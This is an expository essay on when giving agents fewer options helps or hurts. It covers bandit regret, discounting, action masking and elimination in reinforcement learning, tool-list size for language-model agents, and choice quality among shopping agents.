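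The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that for any learning method there is some set of arms on which regret is at least a constant times √(KT). For 10,000 pulls:

10 arms: √(10 × 10,000) ≈ 316

100 arms: √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000

These numbers show how the loss grows with the number of arms, not its size. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a constant of 1/8 when payouts have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the arms' average payouts can differ enough, which makes the worst-case losses at least 40 and 125.

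*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a hard case in which every arm pays out half the time, except for one that pays out slightly more often. With 100 arms and 10,000 pulls, the difference is 10 percentage points. A learner that divides its pulls evenly gets 100 per arm, which typically leaves an arm's observed payout rate about 5 points away from the true one. About two of the 99 ordinary arms will therefore look as good as the best arm really is, and the learner needs more pulls to tell them apart.

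Removing 90 ordinary arms would make this much easier, but removing 90 at random would discard the best arm nine times out of ten. The learner's chance of a payout would then be 10 percentage points lower on every pull, for a total loss of 1,000 payouts, as many as it could lose if it kept all 100 arms and never found the best one.

Extra arms do little harm if enough of them are good. According to *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026), when m of the K arms are equally good and better than the rest, the lowest worst-case regret any method can achieve grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like:

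(K − m)/√(Km) × √T

For 10,000 pulls, this comes to about 285 whether there are ten arms and one is best, or 100 arms and ten are best. The result depends on the share of arms that are best, so a designer who removes good and bad arms in equal proportion gains nothing.

The problem can grow much faster when a task takes several steps. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) covers tasks with A actions in which looking W steps ahead is enough to act optimally. It gives an upper limit, proportional to A^W, on the experience a learner needs. If W is 5, halving the number of actions divides that limit by 32, although many learners will need far less experience than the limit.

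### Fewer policies for an inaccurate model

An agent can also benefit from a restriction that leaves all its actions available. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that use data to estimate how the world responds to their actions. Each agent follows the *policy* (a rule that gives an action for every state) that would be best if its estimate were correct. The researchers restricted the policies by making the agent give less weight to distant rewards.

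They did this with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90 percent of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 0.1 percent at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0, the agent considers only immediate rewards. If it knows those rewards and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the agent believes about the effects of its actions.

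Jiang and colleagues proved that raising the discount factor γ can add policies to the set that might be optimal but never removes any. With S states and A actions, the set eventually contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, unless every state offers equally good rewards. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. The larger set may contain a better policy, but also more policies that look good only because of errors in the estimate. An agent that picks one of these has *overfitted* to accidents in its data.

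The researchers tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size. They evaluated every agent at γ = 0.99 but let it plan with a lower γ. With 5 to 50 short records of experience, the best γ for planning was always well below 0.99 on average, and it rose as the agent got more data. The same pattern appeared in a larger task, where a planner simulated possible futures before each action. The planner got the most reward when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and that number grew as it ran more simulations.

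*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that intermediate values did best and that the best value rose with the accuracy of the model. The trade-off persists in newer systems that learn a model of the world with a neural network. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only how far a trained agent looked ahead and found that longer planning was "not uniformly better". Its explanation is slightly different: the model's prediction errors build up with every step.

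### Masking invalid actions

In many games, most actions do nothing in most states. A player can't command a unit that isn't there or open a door where there is none. *Action masking* prevents the agent from selecting actions that are invalid in the current state. The agent's neural network scores every action, and the mask replaces each invalid action's score with a huge negative number before the network converts the scores into probabilities. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 25 percent. Masking one reduces its probability to almost zero and raises the others to about 33 percent each.

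A mask that blocks only actions the game would reject anyway can't remove the best action, so it is as safe as alpha-beta. The older alternative is to leave invalid actions selectable and penalize the agent for trying them. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared the two in a small real-time strategy game where the agent earned points for harvesting resources and returning them to base. The agent usually had only two units it could usefully command, but it could select any square on the map, so a randomly chosen square was valid one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest.

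| Map | Best score with a penalty | Score with a mask | Score when the mask was removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

The penalty column shows the best of four settings, from 0 to −1 per invalid action. With a mask, agents earned their first point within about 400 of the 500,000 training steps. With a penalty, they took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps on the three larger maps. With the largest penalty, agents scored 0 even on the smallest map, apparently because the penalty discouraged them from exploring.

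*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that penalties are a poor way to teach an agent which actions are allowed, because they mix that fixed fact with a reward that varies by chance. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify another problem. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Every time it tries to descend in the corridor, nothing happens, so training lowers the probability of descending. The network uses many of the same parameters for every state, so the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it.

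They observed this in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. An untrained agent standing on a staircase descends with probability of about 0.023. Without a mask, that probability fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of training and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. The agents eventually recovered. With the largest of three networks, the final score was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, a much smaller gap than in Huang and Ontañón's experiment. With the simplest network, the scores were 26.9 and 30.4. A safe mask therefore seems to help most when experience is scarce.

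Masking is now standard in this kind of learning, and researchers have begun to adapt it to language models. In *VAM* (2026), a language model learns chess with a mask that states the allowed moves in words. The model can still choose other moves, but doing so ends the attempt and incurs a fixed penalty. The method becomes equivalent to a true mask only as the penalty grows without limit.

### Learning which actions to eliminate

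A designer can't always write a mask in advance. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) had an agent learn one while playing Zork, a text adventure played by typing commands. When a command makes no sense, the game gives a reply such as "There are no trees to climb". The researchers trained one network to predict these rejections and another to choose among the remaining commands.

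Their method eliminates a command only when the predicted chance of rejection exceeds a threshold by more than a margin of error. If the agent has little evidence about a command in similar situations, the margin is wide and the command stays. They proved that with high probability this never eliminates a valid command, provided the rejections follow a simple linear pattern. A neural network can only approximate that pattern, so in practice the proof gives some support for the method but not a guarantee.

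In one quest, the player has to find a lantern, uncover a hidden entrance and reach a troll. The agent could choose from 215 commands. The quest required 15 of them, and most of the others were for taking irrelevant objects. The agent did much better than one that learned without elimination, and about as well as one that started with only 35 relevant commands.

In the full game, which offers 350 points, the agent scored 39 with 131 commands and 16 with 1,227. Doubling the training raised the first score to 44 but left the second at 16. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the number of commands alone, because the shorter list came from a guide to solving the game and so gave the agent information about which commands mattered. The comparison also suggests that learned elimination was a poor substitute for a list made by someone who knew the solution.

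Narrowing the choice can help people too. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI system selects a smaller set of actions, and a person chooses from that set.

### When removing actions hurts

Designers often delete actions from the whole game, not just from the states where they are invalid. One winner of a competition in the shooter game Doom reduced its 38 buttons and five continuous controls to six choices. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) tested such changes in several games.

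| Task | Actions removed | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II: build marines | All but the necessary ones, from hundreds | Higher final score |
| StarCraft II: gather minerals and gas | All but the necessary ones, from hundreds | Faster learning |
| StarCraft II: two simpler tasks | All but the necessary ones, from hundreds | No gain |
| Obstacle Tower: climb through random levels | Moving backward | Faster learning |
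| Doom: two harder scenarios | Some movement buttons | Lower score |
| Atari: the racing game Enduro | 9 of 18 | Lower score |

Moving backward slowed learning in Obstacle Tower because an agent that acts at random keeps undoing its progress. In Doom, an agent can complete the tasks with only three buttons, but the extra buttons let it do better in a maze or a fight.

The Enduro result is stranger, because the nine extra actions gave the agent nothing new to do. They may have made random exploration more productive by duplicating useful actions, much as having more good arms helps in a bandit problem. Across the Atari games as a whole, removing actions made no clear difference.

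Even a safe mask can do harm if the agent later has to act without it. This section's first table on masking shows that Huang and Ontañón's agents lost between a sixth and more than half of their score when the mask was removed. The score of Zabounidis and colleagues' masked Craftax agent fell from 45.6 to −0.9. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) explains that a masked action produces no learning signal during training, so the agent never learns when to avoid it.

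Zabounidis and colleagues keep the mask during training but also teach the network to predict which actions are valid, so the agent can use its own predictions when the true mask is unavailable. With those predictions, it scored 43.2 in Craftax, almost as much as an agent trained without a mask.

### Irrelevant or rarely needed

An action is irrelevant if, in every state the agent might reach, some other remaining action is at least as good. A rarely needed action is better than all the others in only a few states, but those states may decide the outcome. Suppose a player needs to descend a staircase in only five of 1,000 steps. If that action is removed, the player can never leave the first floor.

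How often an agent uses an action is therefore a poor test of whether the action can be removed, especially for a learning agent. The Craftax agent almost never descended, even on a staircase, because training had suppressed the action before the agent could learn its value. Deleting the agent's least used actions would have prevented it from ever learning to descend.

A better test is to compare results with and without the action, both in the states where it is valid and on the hardest tasks the agent will face. If the rules specify when an action is valid, the designer can mask it everywhere else instead of deleting it. If they don't, Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and, once the agent can learn, adding others back to see whether performance improves. As a precaution, the designer can also follow the reasoning behind Zahavy and colleagues' margin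 of error and keep an action when there is little evidence about it.

Learned masks need the same care. Zabounidis and colleagues compared two ways of training the network to predict which actions are valid. One weighted errors about every action equally, while the other gave more weight to errors that would change what the agent did. When the agents had to rely on these predictions in Craftax, they scored 21.2 with the first method and 43.2 with the second.

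## Language-model agents with fewer tools

Unlike an agent trained on a game, which has the same actions in every match, a language model may have different tools in every conversation and learns about them by reading their descriptions. This makes tools easy to add, but it also means a tool can affect the model's work even if the model never calls it.

### How a model sees its tools

Before the model starts on a request, the harness puts a definition of each tool into the prompt, giving its name, a description and the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model gives its final answer. Many tools now reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a developer publish a *server*, a bundle of tools that works with any compatible agent.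 A user who connects a server for one tool usually gets all of its tools.

Extra tools can do harm by using up context, by resembling other tools and by inviting needless calls.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window* and measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five common servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, measured how many of Alibaba Cloud's tools would fit in various models' context windows. The number ranged from 98 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 774 for Gemini 3 Flash, while one of the company's security services alone needs more than 900. The model also has to process the definitions again at every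 step. For a routine networking task with 60 tools and about ten steps, the estimated cost ranged from 6 cents with Gemini 3 Flash to a dollar with Claude Opus 4.5. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its inputs.

Similar tools are easy to confuse. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports a survey of 1,470 MCP servers, in which 775 tools shared a name with another tool. The most common name was "search", on 32 servers. Some harnesses add a prefix to tell tools with the same name apart, but that doesn't help the model decide between `web_search`, `google_search` and `search_web_tool`. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong inputs, especially when tools have names as similar as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

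An unnecessary tool call wastes a step, and its result stays in the prompt. Most of the tools that Microsoft ran successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766. That is more than GPT-5's context window can hold, so a model that called this tool unnecessarily could not finish its task.

In all three cases, it is false to assume that choosing takes no effort and involves no mistakes. A model with unlimited context and perfect judgement could keep every tool without doing worse.

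### Tool-space interference

Microsoft researchers use the term *tool-space interference* for situations in which "otherwise reasonable tools or agents, when co-present, reduce end-to-end effectiveness". The system may take more steps, cost more to run, recover poorly from errors or fail outright.

Their example is Magentic-One, a team of agents that can browse the web, use a command line and write code. If a developer adds an agent with tools for GitHub, the code-hosting site, the team can do GitHub tasks through the website, the command line or the new tools. Each route works well by itself. But switching to another version of the code in the browser doesn't switch it on the command line, and logging in through one route doesn't log the team in through the others. A team that mixes routes can therefore lose track of the state of its work. Removing any two of the routes would prevent this,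 but so would always using the same one.

The survey shows that the conditions for interference are common, but it didn't compare agents with and without the extra tools. It also suggests that interference usually comes from combining servers, since most servers offered four tools or fewer, although the largest offered 256.

Two tools that interfere with each other need a different remedy from a list that is too long. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) recommends adding extensions one at a time and measuring the results after each. If results drop when extension C joins A and B, the developer tests C with each of the others separately. If C does harm only alongside A, the two conflict, and rewording a description may be enough to fix it. If C does harm whenever the total passes a certain size, the context is overloaded and the developer has to remove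 something. The article reports that an extension that helps on its own can do harm alongside just one other, but its percentages are only illustrations, so other sources are needed to establish the size of the effect.

### Shorter lists at GitHub and Anthropic

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had about 40 built-in tools in the editor VS Code. With the full list, the agent ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and called ones that the task didn't need. GitHub then tested a version that gave the model only 13 of them at the start, for reading a project's structure, reading and editing files, searching, and using the command line. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate on programming benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. In a test with real users, responses finished an average of 0.4 seconds sooner.

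The gain is modest. One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, so a 2-point gain there is ten tasks, and GitHub doesn't say how much the results varied between runs. The agent also saw fewer tools at first but could still use all of them. GitHub put the other 27 or so into four groups, such as testing tools and web tools, and the model could open a group whenever it needed to.

Anthropic reports larger gains from a similar change. Its tool search feature leaves most tool definitions out of the prompt and gives the model a tool for finding them. In a typical case with more than 50 tools, the model starts with about 500 tokens of definitions instead of 72,000, then loads the three to five tools it needs. On internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

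The newer model gained 8.6 points and the older one 25, but the newer model had fewer failures to prevent. Tool search eliminated 42 percent of its failures and 49 percent of the older model's, so the smaller gain in points is only weak evidence that better models have less need of a short list. Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or tools, so it's hard to say how far these results apply elsewhere.

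OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (2026) describes a test of a later model on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a public benchmark, with all 36 of its servers connected. Putting the servers behind tool search cut the number of tokens by 47 percent but left accuracy unchanged, so a long list of tools can use more tokens without causing more mistakes. The two companies used different models, tests and search methods, so the contrast between their results doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

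### A shorter list can omit the right tool

When the harness shortlists tools, it may leave out the one the model needs. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measures both this risk and the benefit of giving the model fewer tools to mix up.

They pooled 370 functions from a standard benchmark, including near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. For each request, a program ranked all the functions by how well their descriptions matched its words. A second program went down the ranking and decided after each function whether to stop or add another. The researchers trained this program by trial and error. If it stopped with K of the N functions on the list and the right one was among them, its reward was:

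log₂(N/K)

A list without the right function scores 0. With 370 functions, a list that contains the right one scores about 8.5 if it has one function and 6.2 if it has five. Each doubling of the list's length lowers this score by 1, because a longer list is more likely to contain the right function by luck.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose exactly one function from the list. When the right function was on an adaptive list, Claude chose it 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.1 percent for a fixed list of five. But these percentages leave out every request for which the right function was missing. Counting all 120 test requests, the fixed list did slightly better, with 73.3 percent against 71.7. In numbers of requests, with the adaptive results averaged over three training runs:

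| List | Average length | Right function missing | Shown but not chosen | Chosen correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked function only | 1 | 42 | 0 | 78 |
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 28 | 6 | 86 |
| Top five | 5 | 19 | 13 | 88 |

Giving Claude a longer list of functions reduces failures caused by a missing function but increases failures caused by choosing the wrong one. Lengthening the list helps only while the first kind of failure falls faster than the second rises.

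The two headline percentages also cover different requests, because each counts only those where the list contained the right function. For 78 requests, the right function ranked first, so it was on both lists, and Claude chose it 75 times from the adaptive list and 74 times from the list of five. For 23 others, it ranked second to fifth, so it was always on the list of five, and Claude chose it 14 times. It was on the adaptive list for about 14 of those 23, and Claude chose it about 11 times. Many of the requests left out of the adaptive percentage were therefore difficult for Claude. Leaving them out would have raised the rate from 87.1 to about 90 percent even if Claude had chosen no better than it did from lists of five. Shorter lists probably helped Claude choose, but by less than the full 6-point gap.

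As a safeguard, the adaptive program discards few tools when it has little evidence about them, much like Zahavy and colleagues' learner in Zork. On another benchmark, where the ranking put the right tool first only a third of the time, the program showed about 81 of the 100 candidates. With a better ranking, it showed two or three.

### The cost of having any tools

For some tasks, a model does best with no tools. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, describe a "tool-use tax", the loss of accuracy caused by the procedure of calling tools. They gave three models school mathematics problems, most of them padded with irrelevant but plausible text. Each model either reasoned in writing or worked as an agent with a calculator. They also tested two intermediate conditions to separate the possible causes of any difference.

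| Accuracy (percent) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-calling format, but no tools | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The calculator agents scored 14 to 33 percentage points lower than ordinary reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the calling procedure, which lowered scores by 28 to 54 points, while the calculator's answers raised them by 21 to 28. This split probably exaggerates both the harm from the procedure and the benefit of the answers, though it doesn't affect the overall loss. A useless reply is likely to make a model that relies on the calculator fail, so the split counts that failure as harm from the procedure and counts avoiding it as a benefit of a working calculator.

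The irrelevant text doesn't explain the loss either, since the gap was slightly larger on the original problems. More likely, these models could already do the arithmetic, so the calculator added little and gave them more chances to stop early or combine results wrongly. On questions that required finding facts in a set of passages, the loss was only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

The study provides little evidence about long lists of tools, because the mathematics agents had only one. Its models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. Still, even one harmless and relevant tool lowered accuracy in this study.

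### Vercel's agent with two tools

The best-known success story about removing tools has the weakest data. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes d0, an agent that answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. In the code Vercel published, the old version has 17 tools, for jobs such as searching the data catalogue, planning an analysis and checking a query's syntax. The new version has two tools, one that runs database queries, as before, and one that runs any command on a command line. Both versions use Claude Opus 4.5.

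| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |

The rise from 80 to 100 percent is a difference of one query out of five. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time will get all five right about a third of the time. The reported step counts are also puzzling, because Vercel says the old version averaged about 12 steps, or 60 for five queries, but that its failed run alone took 100. The time saved is harder to dismiss, since the new version was faster on every query.

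Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show that the agent did better with fewer options, because the agent could do much more with its shorter list of tools. A command line can search files, combine the results and run programs, including ones the agent has just written. The new agent can also read the company's data definitions directly, while the old one got summaries that the developers had prepared. Vercel's explanation is that the old tools constrained the model's reasoning, which is an argument for more freedom. Vercel adds that the change worked only because the files were already well organized and documented.

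Vercel also removed most of the old version's instructions and the code that selected information for the model, so having fewer tools may not have caused the improvement. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes a similar change to an agent that looks for problems in proposed code changes. GitHub replaced the agent's four specialized tools for exploring code with three general ones modelled on standard command-line programs. The new tools were better maintained, and other GitHub agents already used them, but in benchmarks reviews became more expensive and caught fewer problems.

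Records of the agent's steps showed why. The instructions that came with the new tools were written for a general coding assistant, which may need to understand a whole project before changing it. The review agent therefore searched widely, guessed at file names and read far more than it needed, and all of this text stayed in its context. GitHub rewrote the instructions to make the agent start from the proposed change, search for specific evidence and open a file only after identifying the lines it needed. With the same three tools, the average review then cost about 20 percent less than before the switch, at the same quality.

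Similar instructions didn't produce the same gain in GitHub's command-line assistant, where users often want the agent to explore. If GitHub had stopped after the first benchmark, it might have concluded that the agent needed its old tools back. Anyone who changes the tools and instructions together, as Vercel did, could make the opposite mistake and credit the shorter tool list for a gain that came from better instructions.

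### When a long list does no harm

The most direct comparison of long and short tool lists found that large models did better with the long one. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which models answer questions about tables of data using 100 simple tools, such as one that averages a column and one that filters rows. The models can't write code or see the data directly, and hard questions take them about 16 tool calls. The researchers gave each model either all 100 tools or only those used in one verified solution to the question.

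| Percent correct | Easy, needed tools only | Easy, all 100 | Hard, needed tools only | Hard, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.0 | 98.3 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5 | 97.3 | 64.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.1 | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 87.6 | 93.7 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| xLAM-3B | 56.0 | 46.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| xLAM-1B | 42.8 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The small models did much worse with the long list of 100 tools. The smallest kept about a quarter of its score on easy questions, even though its makers had trained it specifically to call tools. The larger models lost almost nothing from the longer list, and the extra tools gave them other ways to reach the answer. An agent that gets a column's name wrong, for example, can list the columns and try again, but only if it has a tool for listing them. A set of tools that is sufficient for one solution may be too small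 for an agent that makes mistakes or approaches the question differently.

InData also supports the view that Vercel's agent benefited from a more powerful tool. When gpt-oss-120b could write Python code instead of calling the 100 tools, its score on hard questions rose from 69.6 to 94.0 percent. The comparison favours code, because K and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five models had written working programs that all gave the same answer. But this selection is unlikely to explain the whole 24-point gain.

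Models can sometimes ignore extra tools that don't help them. In an appendix, *ToolDreamer* (Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which models were given the correct tools for a request plus randomly chosen irrelevant ones, for a total of 10 to 128. GPT-4.1, whose provider allows at most 128 tools, called the right tool with suitable inputs about as often with 128 as with 10. Qwen3's results also changed little up to about 50 tools, beyond which the tool definitions no longer fit in its context window.

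Li and colleagues found the opposite with Alibaba Cloud's tools. As the list grew, accuracy fell, and the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8 to 19 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups added different kinds of tools. A tool picked at random from a large collection seldom resembles the right one, whereas tools for managing the same company's networks and servers have much in common. Alibaba's tool definitions were also very long, at nearly 1,400 tokens each for some models. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to how much they hurt performance unless one also knows how similar they are and how long their definitions are.

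Other benchmarks give mixed results. In *MCPVerse* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet and two other recent models improved when they moved from a small set of tools to a larger one, while the rest declined. The steepest declines, including GPT-5's, happened because those models' interfaces couldn't accept that many tools and the researchers had to describe the tools in ordinary text. Models that could accept a still larger set did worse with it. In *MCPAgentBench* (2025), the performance of three models trended slightly downward as irrelevant tools were added to the list. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave extra tools to agents that otherwise operate a computer through its screen, and most of them completed more tasks in fewer steps. These tools gave the agents faster ways to do the work, which can easily outweigh the drawbacks of a longer list.

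Models still differ widely on *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests planning with very large sets of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 percent, while most other models scored below 60 and the two weakest scored 0. The tasks are hard, but the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of tools, because the models weren't also tested with a short list of tools.

The available evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 is mostly advice from their makers. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that accuracy falls when more than 30 to 50 tools are loaded at once, and it turns tool search on by default. OpenAI's *Tool search*, a guide whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, recommends keeping each group to fewer than ten tools and comparing results with and without tool search. Neither source gives experimental results for these models. The advice suggests that long tool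 lists still have disadvantages, but much of the disadvantage could be the extra tokens and time that OpenAI measured in GPT-5.4.

### Which tools to show when accuracy is the aim

A developer whose agent has too many tools can delete some, group them, let the model load them on demand, or have the harness shortlist tools for each request. With any of these methods, the model will sometimes need a tool that isn't in its context.

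| Method | Can the agent still get the missing tool? | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | No | Any task that has no workaround |
| Grouping | Yes, by opening the right group | Extra steps, and some tasks if it opens the wrong groups |
| Loading on demand | Yes, if it searches and the search finds the tool | An extra step, or the task if the search fails |
| Adaptive shortlist | Only if the harness lets it ask for more | The task, if it can't ask |

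Deleting a tool is safest when it duplicates another. If two tools search the web equally well, removing one loses no capability and prevents confusion. Deleting a tool because the agent seldom uses it is much riskier, since some tasks may fail without it. GitHub chose its 13 core tools partly from usage statistics, but it grouped the others instead of deleting them, so if it left a needed tool out of the core set, the agent would usually need only an extra step to reach it.

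**Grouping** works only if the model can tell from a group's name and summary what is inside. GitHub describes a user who asks the agent to fix a bug and merge the result into another version of the code. The model would often open the search tools, the documentation tools and the local version-control tools before it found the merge tool among those for GitHub. To avoid such detours, GitHub now compares each request with the descriptions of all the tools and puts the likely ones in front of the model at the start. In benchmarks, the model could already see the right tool 94.5 percent of the time when it needed it, compared with 69 percent for the old fixed list. (Grouping has no value as a security measure, because the agent can still use every tool.)

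**Loading on demand** saves the most context, but the model must first infer that a useful tool might exist. In OpenAI's system, the model gets the name and description of each tool it could load, or only those of each group if the developer has grouped the tools. Anthropic's search returns up to five tools at a time, and the model can search again if none is suitable. The search is often the weak point. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), which tested 12 models on everyday tasks, found that retrieving the right tools was the main bottleneck.

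One reason is that people describe what they want, not the tools that would provide it. In an example from Sengupta and colleagues, the most useful tool for a user planning a barbecue is a weather forecast, but the request never mentions the weather. Their method asks a language model to describe tools that would help, then searches for real tools that match. This improved the results, but on a benchmark with tens of thousands of tools, the best version found only 54 percent of the needed tools in its top ten. Li and colleagues did far better with more than 3,000 cloud tools, finding the right one in the top 15 for 98 percent of requests. Their search matches both meanings and exact words, which works well when tool names describe what the tools do. They also found that some tools work only after others have run, so they store known sequences and return all the tools in a sequence together.

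**An adaptive shortlist** saves the model from searching, but if the model can't ask for more tools, then for that request a missing tool might as well not exist. Suppose the shortlist contains the right tool with probability c, and the model chooses it with probability a when it is there. The chance of success is then c × a. A list of everything always contains the right tool, so the shortlist does better only if:

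c > (accuracy with the full list) / (accuracy with the shortlist)

If a model chooses correctly 90 percent of the time from the full list and 97 percent from a shortlist that includes the right tool, the shortlist has to include that tool at least 93 percent of the time to match the full list. Li and colleagues' search would meet that standard. With a search that finds only 54 percent of the needed tools, the model would choose correctly much less often than with the full list, unless the full list was too long to use at all. The better a model is at ignoring irrelevant tools, the closer to perfect the shortlist has to be. The shortlist can miss more tools if the model can search again when it doesn't see a suitable one, because an omission then usually adds a step instead of making the task fail.

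Anthropic recommends loading all the tools when there are fewer than about ten and their definitions are short. With more tools, grouping them or loading them on demand is usually a better starting point than deleting some, since the agent can recover from a poor guess about what it will need. Anthropic suggests keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and deferring the rest, while OpenAI generally advises against mixing loaded and deferred tools in its system for building agents. A developer can choose between these approaches by running the same tasks both ways, with the same instructions, and counting separately the failures where the right tool was missing and those where the model could see it but chose another. If the right tool was missing in most failures, the model needs to see more tools or have a better way of finding them. If the model mostly chose wrongly, it needs a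 shorter list or clearer descriptions.

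## More candidates and a worse choice: shopping agents and best-of-N selection

A shopping agent chooses among sellers much as it chooses among tools, and a longer list can lead to worse choices there too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated market where language models act for both customers and businesses. Each of 100 customers wants one to three items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches among 300 businesses, asks some of them about menus, prices and amenities, and pays for one of the offers it gets. An order that includes everything the customer wanted is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. The customer's gain is the order's value minus the price paid, and *consumer welfare* is the sum of all customers' gains.

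The researchers varied the maximum number of search results from 3 to 100. The market had the same businesses throughout, so a longer list changed only the options displayed. The approximate totals below come from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post about the study. The best possible total was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
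| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65% |

The percentages for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 come from the paper, so they don't exactly match the rounded totals. The blog post's text gives GPT-5's final total as 1,400, but the description of its chart gives about 1,100, which fits the paper's 44 percent. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal setting.

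Even where welfare fell the most, the agent may still have chosen well most of the time. A suitable order at the average price adds that price to the customer's welfare, and an unsuitable one subtracts it. If 100 orders all cost the average price and were all suitable at first, replacing 33 with unsuitable ones at the same price would lower welfare by about two thirds.

### Why longer lists led to worse purchases

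Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents choose worse from longer lists partly because they tend to accept early offers. In a separate test, agents took the first of three offers between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. With a longer list, an agent may start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, so the first offer is more likely to be bad. But GPT-4o, which took the first offer every time in at least one of the test markets, lost the least when the list grew. Accepting early offers may contribute to the losses, but it doesn't explain why some models lost so much more than others.

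A Microsoft talk on *Magentic Marketplace* instead attributes the losses to agents contacting too few businesses. That could explain why a longer list doesn't help, but not why it hurts, since an agent that contacts only five businesses could contact the same five from either list. The explanation also doesn't fit the message counts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent only about 5 to 10 messages per customer at every list length and lost the least, while Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 100 with the longest list and lost 21 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 sent 10 to 15 messages, but many went to businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted. It therefore seems to matter more which businesses an agent contacts than how many.

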